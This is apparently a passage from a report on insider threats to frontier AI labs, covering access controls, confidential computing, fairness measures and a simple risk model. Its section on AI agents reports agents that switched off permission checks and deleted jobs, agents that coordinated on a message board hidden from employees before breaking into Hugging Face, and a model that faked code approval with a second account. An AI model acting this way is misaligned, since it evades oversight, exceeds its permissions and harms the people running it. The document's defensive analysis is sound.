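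Somebody still administers the machine that an interface runs on, and confidential computing is meant to protect the weights from that person too. The weights stay encrypted in storage and in transit. A protected area of the processor decrypts them for use, and the hardware blocks the machine's administrators from reading them there. Before a separate system releases the decryption key, it checks a signed report from the chip that identifies the running software. If an administrator changes the software, the report changes and the system withholds the key. Debugging is slower because engineers can't look inside the protected memory either. The protection also depends on whoever approves the software, so that approval needs two people as well.

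Confidential computing is not among the ten notable controls in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. OpenAI lists hardware-backed security and "strong cryptographic safeguards" among its protections, and these could include confidential computing.

### Access after someone leaves

More than half the saboteurs in Keeney and colleagues' study were former employees or contractors, so promptly removing access is one of the cheapest protections against revenge. Disabling the main account takes a minute, but it is hard to find every shared password, key stored in a script, forgotten server and secretly created account. In Joshua Schulte's case, the CIA removed his administrator rights but allegedly missed the underlying server. Short-lived permissions help because they expire even if nobody remembers them. At Anthropic, users of privileged cloud accounts have to log in again every hour.

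Removing access promptly does much less to stop employees who steal for a new job. Xuechen Li allegedly copied xAI's files three days before resigning, and many of CERT's "entitled independents" also stole before they left. A lab can review a departing employee's recent downloads and end their access to weights on the day they give notice. It loses nothing by doing this politely and for every departing employee, and one executive in Shaw and Sellers's cases later blamed an attack on how rudely security staff handled a dismissal.

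### What labs have in place, and what it has cost

Anthropic says it protects its more dangerous models with more than 100 security controls. Besides those above, staff computers run only approved software, and only approved devices can log in to systems that contain weights. In summer 2025, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that OpenAI required fingerprint scans to enter sensitive labs, blocked internal systems from the internet by default, and had cut part of its infrastructure off from outside networks. OpenAI also developed important projects under "tenting," which restricts code, data and conversation to people admitted to the project. A later OpenAI statement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use*, mentions access controls, limits on outgoing data and an insider-risk program.

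These are mostly the companies' own descriptions, and outsiders can't easily check them. Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten controls in the August 2026 version of its list, without identifying which six.

The resources that security takes are easier to see. In May 2025, 5.2% of Anthropic's employees worked in security or related roles. During the 2026 security drive, the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, took some researchers off model training, and paused most new product features. Most teams had finished by early summer.

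OpenAI tightened its research systems in summer 2026 after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says this work caused "great cost and delays to frontier research." The company suspended one kind of training for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release. It also estimated that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. Most of this money, time and computing power was spent in response to AI agents and outside attackers, so not all of it should be counted as spent on protection from employees.

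Stricter isolation would reduce productivity more. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes of its main research systems under extreme security, largely to find out how much this would reduce productivity, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It has not published a figure.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026) argues that labs should first apply the strictest controls to the internal models that pose the most risk, such as versions without safeguards. This would reduce the burden, since most researchers could work much as before, and the lab would learn how disruptive the controls are before extending them.

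### Who is left

*Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier labs at roughly RAND's SL3, a level meant to protect against insiders. Anthropic's account is less favorable and probably more reliable. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic still excluded sophisticated insiders, its term for those who can get access to the weights. It said that no frontier developer could yet stop such insiders and the most capable states.

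Administrators are the clearest gap in access controls because they run them. A lab can divide their work, so that the people who manage storage don't hold the encryption keys, and can send logs to a system that those people can't edit. Few executives know how to copy a model, but a subordinate may find it hard to refuse a chief executive's request. Executives' requests should therefore go to someone who doesn't report to them.

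Two-person approval looks almost perfect if each employee's willingness to steal is independent of the others'. Suppose 50 employees have access and each has a one in 10,000 chance of being willing to steal in a given year. The chance that at least one is willing is about 0.5%. There are 1,225 possible pairs, so the chance that at least two are willing in the same year is about 1,225 × (1/10,000)², or one in 80,000.

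People don't always act independently, though. The insiders CERT calls "ambitious leaders" recruited other employees to help them steal. A team that believes the lab has cheated all of them, or broken a promise about safety, could also include both the thief and the approver. Fair treatment may be more useful against a shared grievance like this than against a lone thief, whom the requirement for a second signature already stops.

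Access controls are also weaker against sabotage than against theft, because an engineer who trains a model has to be able to change it. Anthropic requires extra review and a verified signature for some changes to sensitive code, which makes a harmful change harder to slip in. It has also built a prototype that checks whether a model's answers come from a particular set of weights, which could expose someone who secretly replaced a model with an altered one. Neither measure would reliably catch a subtle flaw that an expert introduced during training.

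Finally, there is everyone who knows how the lab trains its models, whom controls on the weights don't restrain.

### An illustrative model of yearly attempts

A simple formula can compare the two approaches:

yearly attempts = people with access × (disgruntled share × attempt rate of the disgruntled + attempt rate from other motives)

Every input is an assumption.

| Input | Assumed value | Where it comes from |
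|---|---|---|
| People with access | 1,000 | Invented |
| Disgruntled share | 18% | Gallup's "actively disengaged" US workers, whom CERT's simulation treated as disgruntled |
| Yearly attempt rate among the disgruntled | 0.2% | An assumption in the same simulation |
| Yearly attempt rate from other motives, for everyone | 0.01% | Invented |

With no new measures, the result is

1,000 × (0.18 × 0.002 + 0.0001) = 0.46

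or about one attempt every two years.

| Change | People with access | Disgruntled | Attempts a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 18% | 0.46 |
| Halve disgruntlement | 1,000 | 9% | 0.28 |
| Cut access | 50 | 18% | 0.023 |
| Both | 50 | 9% | 0.014 |
| Cut access, which causes resentment | 50 | 27% | 0.032 |

Cutting access lowers the number of attempts by 95%, compared with 39% for halving disgruntlement. Resentment at the cut offsets very little of its benefit. Even if all 50 people who kept their access became disgruntled, there would be only about 0.1 attempts a year.

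Halving disgruntlement would prevent one attempt about every five and a half years before the lab cuts access, and one about every 110 years afterward. Fair treatment therefore improves the security of weights most at a lab with poor access controls, but that lab would gain even more by fixing those controls.

The absolute numbers are probably too high. At the assumed rates, three labs like this one would have about four attempts in three years, but no theft of weights by an employee has been publicly confirmed. Controls might have stopped some attempts, or nobody noticed them, though it seems more likely that the assumed rates are too high. Dividing both attempt rates by ten would divide every result by ten and leave the comparison unchanged.

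The balance between the two rates matters more. Under these assumptions, grievance accounts for 78% of attempts, which fits sabotage much better than theft. If grievance accounted for 20%, near the middle of the range in Herbig's data on spies, halving disgruntlement would lower the total by only 10%, while cutting access would still lower it by 95%.

### Whether the people who keep access are typical

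The 95% figure assumes that the 50 people who keep their access are no more likely to steal than the 950 who lose it. They could be less likely, since the lab can choose them carefully and has time to vet them. They could also be more likely, because researchers who built the model may feel that it belongs to them, as many entitled independents did, and administrators know better than anyone how to avoid being caught.

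Halving disgruntlement would prevent as many attempts as cutting access only if the remaining 50 employees were about 12 times as likely to steal as the average employee. That ratio seems too high for an ordinary group of engineers, but not for one that a foreign intelligence service has targeted.

A recruiter doesn't choose employees at random. If only 50 people can copy the weights, those are the people to bribe, threaten or flatter. Suppose that all the attempts from other motives come from such recruitment and simply move to the 50. The 0.1 attempts a year from that source then remain after the cut, and the total is

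50 × 0.18 × 0.002 + 0.1 = 0.118

This is five times the earlier result for cutting access, but still less than half the result for halving disgruntlement. Nearly all the remaining risk comes from recruitment, so better management would have to help by getting people to report recruitment attempts, not by removing grievances.

More people may also have access than the list shows. If 50 people are authorized but another 150 can reach the weights through old accounts or a shared server, there would be 0.092 attempts a year, four times as many as the lab believes.

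### Sabotage and stolen knowledge

A lab can't train models if only 50 people know how. Suppose compartmentalization, such as OpenAI's tenting, reduces the number of people who know an important method from 1,000 to 600, with the other assumptions unchanged.

| Change | People who know | Disgruntled | Attempts a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 18% | 0.46 |
| Halve disgruntlement | 1,000 | 9% | 0.28 |
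| Compartmentalize | 600 | 18% | 0.28 |
| Both | 600 | 9% | 0.17 |
| Compartmentalize, which causes resentment | 600 | 27% | 0.38 |

Fair treatment now reduces risk as much as the access control does, and resentment removes more than half of the control's benefit. If the lab could not cut the number of people with access below about 720, resentment would cancel the benefit.

These figures overstate how much fairness measures would reduce theft of know-how, because people who take know-how usually want a new job or their own company. If other motives produced attempts at 0.1% a year, ten times the assumed rate, grievance would account for 26% of the total. Halving disgruntlement would then lower attempts by 13%, while compartmentalization would lower them by 40%, or by 32% if it caused resentment.

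The table fits sabotage better. Many researchers need to change code and training data, so a lab can't limit that access to 50 people, and grievance was a motive in most known cases of sabotage. Fairness measures and access controls may be about equally useful against it.

The two kinds of risk also affect each other. The 950 people who lose access to the weights still know how the lab works, and some of them will resent the loss. If disgruntlement rose to 27% among all 1,000 employees, the figure in the first row of the table would rise from 0.46 to 0.64 attempts a year. If the two kinds of attempt did equal harm, that increase would offset about two fifths of what the lab gained by protecting the weights. Stolen weights are usually more dangerous in the short run, so cutting access would still make sense, but the lab would have good reason to avoid causing resentment.

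A lab could make new access controls fairer partly by consulting staff first. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends that labs survey their staff widely about what they want from a more secure workplace and how new controls would affect their work. In organizational justice terms, this gives employees a voice in the decision. Greenberg's factory study suggests that a full and respectful explanation also helps, although nobody has tested either approach on researchers who lose access to a model.

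### Speed, cost and side benefits

If someone may be copying a model today, only access controls can help. A lab can suspend an account in minutes, although a thorough overhaul of its controls took Anthropic months. A lab can also improve how supervisors treat staff day to day fairly quickly, as Greenberg's trial with nurses' supervisors suggests. Trust takes longer to rebuild, and OpenAI's former employees could reasonably have stayed suspicious for years after the company dropped its threat to their equity.

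Fairness measures differ in how much time and money they require. Training 100 supervisors for two days takes 200 working days, less than one person's working year, and an honest explanation of a bad decision may take an hour. By contrast, a 10% increase in OpenAI's stock compensation for 2025 would have cost about $600 million. A lab whose aim is security should therefore start with how managers behave and how it makes decisions.

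The best argument for fairness measures may be their side benefits, such as retaining staff. Suppose 120 people who know the lab's methods leave each year, and fairer management persuades a quarter of them to stay. Then 30 fewer people take that knowledge elsewhere each year. Most of them would never have stolen anything, but the lab still benefits from keeping them. Access controls can't produce this benefit, and heavy-handed ones may cause more people to leave.

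Fair treatment can also lead colleagues to report attempted thefts. Suppose, with invented figures, that colleagues notice half of all attempts and report 40% of those in time to stop them, so 80% of attempts go ahead. If better treatment raises the reporting rate to 60%, 70% go ahead, and thefts fall by an eighth. If grievance accounts for 20% of attempts, halving it lowers attempts by only a tenth. Reporting works whatever the thief's motive, so fair treatment could easily prevent more thefts by increasing reporting than by reducing grievance. However, no study has measured how fair treatment affects reports of theft at an AI lab.

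Access controls also have side benefits. They stop outsiders who have stolen an employee's password. They also protect staff, because there is less point in threatening an engineer who can't get the weights on their own.

### AI agents with access

Both people and AI agents now have access at frontier labs. The agents write code, run experiments and launch other agents, often using an employee's permissions. Apollo Research's *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* argues that organizations should treat an AI model with privileged access as an insider. Its examples come from the US government, where most insider-threat rules apply only to "a person" or "personnel" and so may not cover a model.

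Apollo Research calls the risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the one that human staff pose. This fairly describes the access and the possible damage, but the remedies differ. Apollo Research proposes testing, monitoring and control measures for AI models, but nothing like a raise or an appeals process, because those have no known effect on what an agent does. It also acknowledges that a model that behaves badly in an adversarial test may not behave the same way in use.

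An incident at Anthropic shows that the concern is practical. According to the blog post on Anthropic's August 2026 report, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources, and the company wasn't logging that employee's AI use. Old instructions led the agent to launch other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of those deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out only because of the deletion. It believes the agent was trying to delete its own jobs but has no record to confirm this. Anthropic says controls it has since added would very likely have prevented the agents from skipping the checks.

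At OpenAI, agents worked together for months before the Hugging Face break-in, leaving notes on a message board that employees didn't know about, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). An approval system that relies on agents to check one another may therefore not be safe. In a UK government test in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and used a second account to fake approval for it. A lab that requires two approvals for access to its weights therefore has to make sure that they come from two different people, for example by using a physical key that someone has to touch.

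The main access controls can restrict agents as well as people. An agent can't send out a model if the cluster blocks outgoing traffic, and it can't use access that its user no longer has. In the formula, a lab can count agents' accounts along with people's, but the grievance term for agents is zero. As agents do more of the work, fair treatment will probably address a smaller share of the insider risk. But an aggrieved employee who directs a hundred agents can do more damage than one working alone, so human grievance could still matter a great deal.

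### Measures against motives

The ratings in the table are judgments based on the evidence about each measure, and they apply mainly to weights. "Strong" means the measure should stop or deter most attempts of that kind if the lab applies it well. A lab also has to allow for carelessness and AI agents, although neither is a motive in the ordinary sense.

| Measure | Grievance | Gain or a new job | Foreign recruitment or pressure | Conviction | Carelessness | AI agents |
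|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer people with access | Strong, but may cause resentment | Strong | Some: recruiters target those who remain | Strong | Strong | Strong, if it covers their accounts |
| Two-person approval | Strong against one person | Strong against one person | Some | Some: colleagues may agree | Some | Some: needs real people |
| Limits on outgoing data | Strong against theft, none against sabotage | Strong | Some | Strong against release | Some | Strong |
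| Hardened interfaces and confidential computing | Strong against theft, some against sabotage | Strong | Strong | Strong against release | Strong | Strong |
| Prompt removal at departure | Strong against revenge after leaving | Little: most act earlier | Little | Some | Some | Some |
| Narrow monitoring | Some | Strong | Some | Little | Some | Strong, where it covers them |
| Vetting | Little | Some | Some | Little | Little | None |
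| Unvested equity | Mixed: can cause envy | Some | Little | Little | None | None |
| Fair decisions and complaint channels | Some | Little | Some, through early reports | Some | Little | None |
| Supportive management | Some | Little | Some, through early reports | Little, and can backfire | Little | None |
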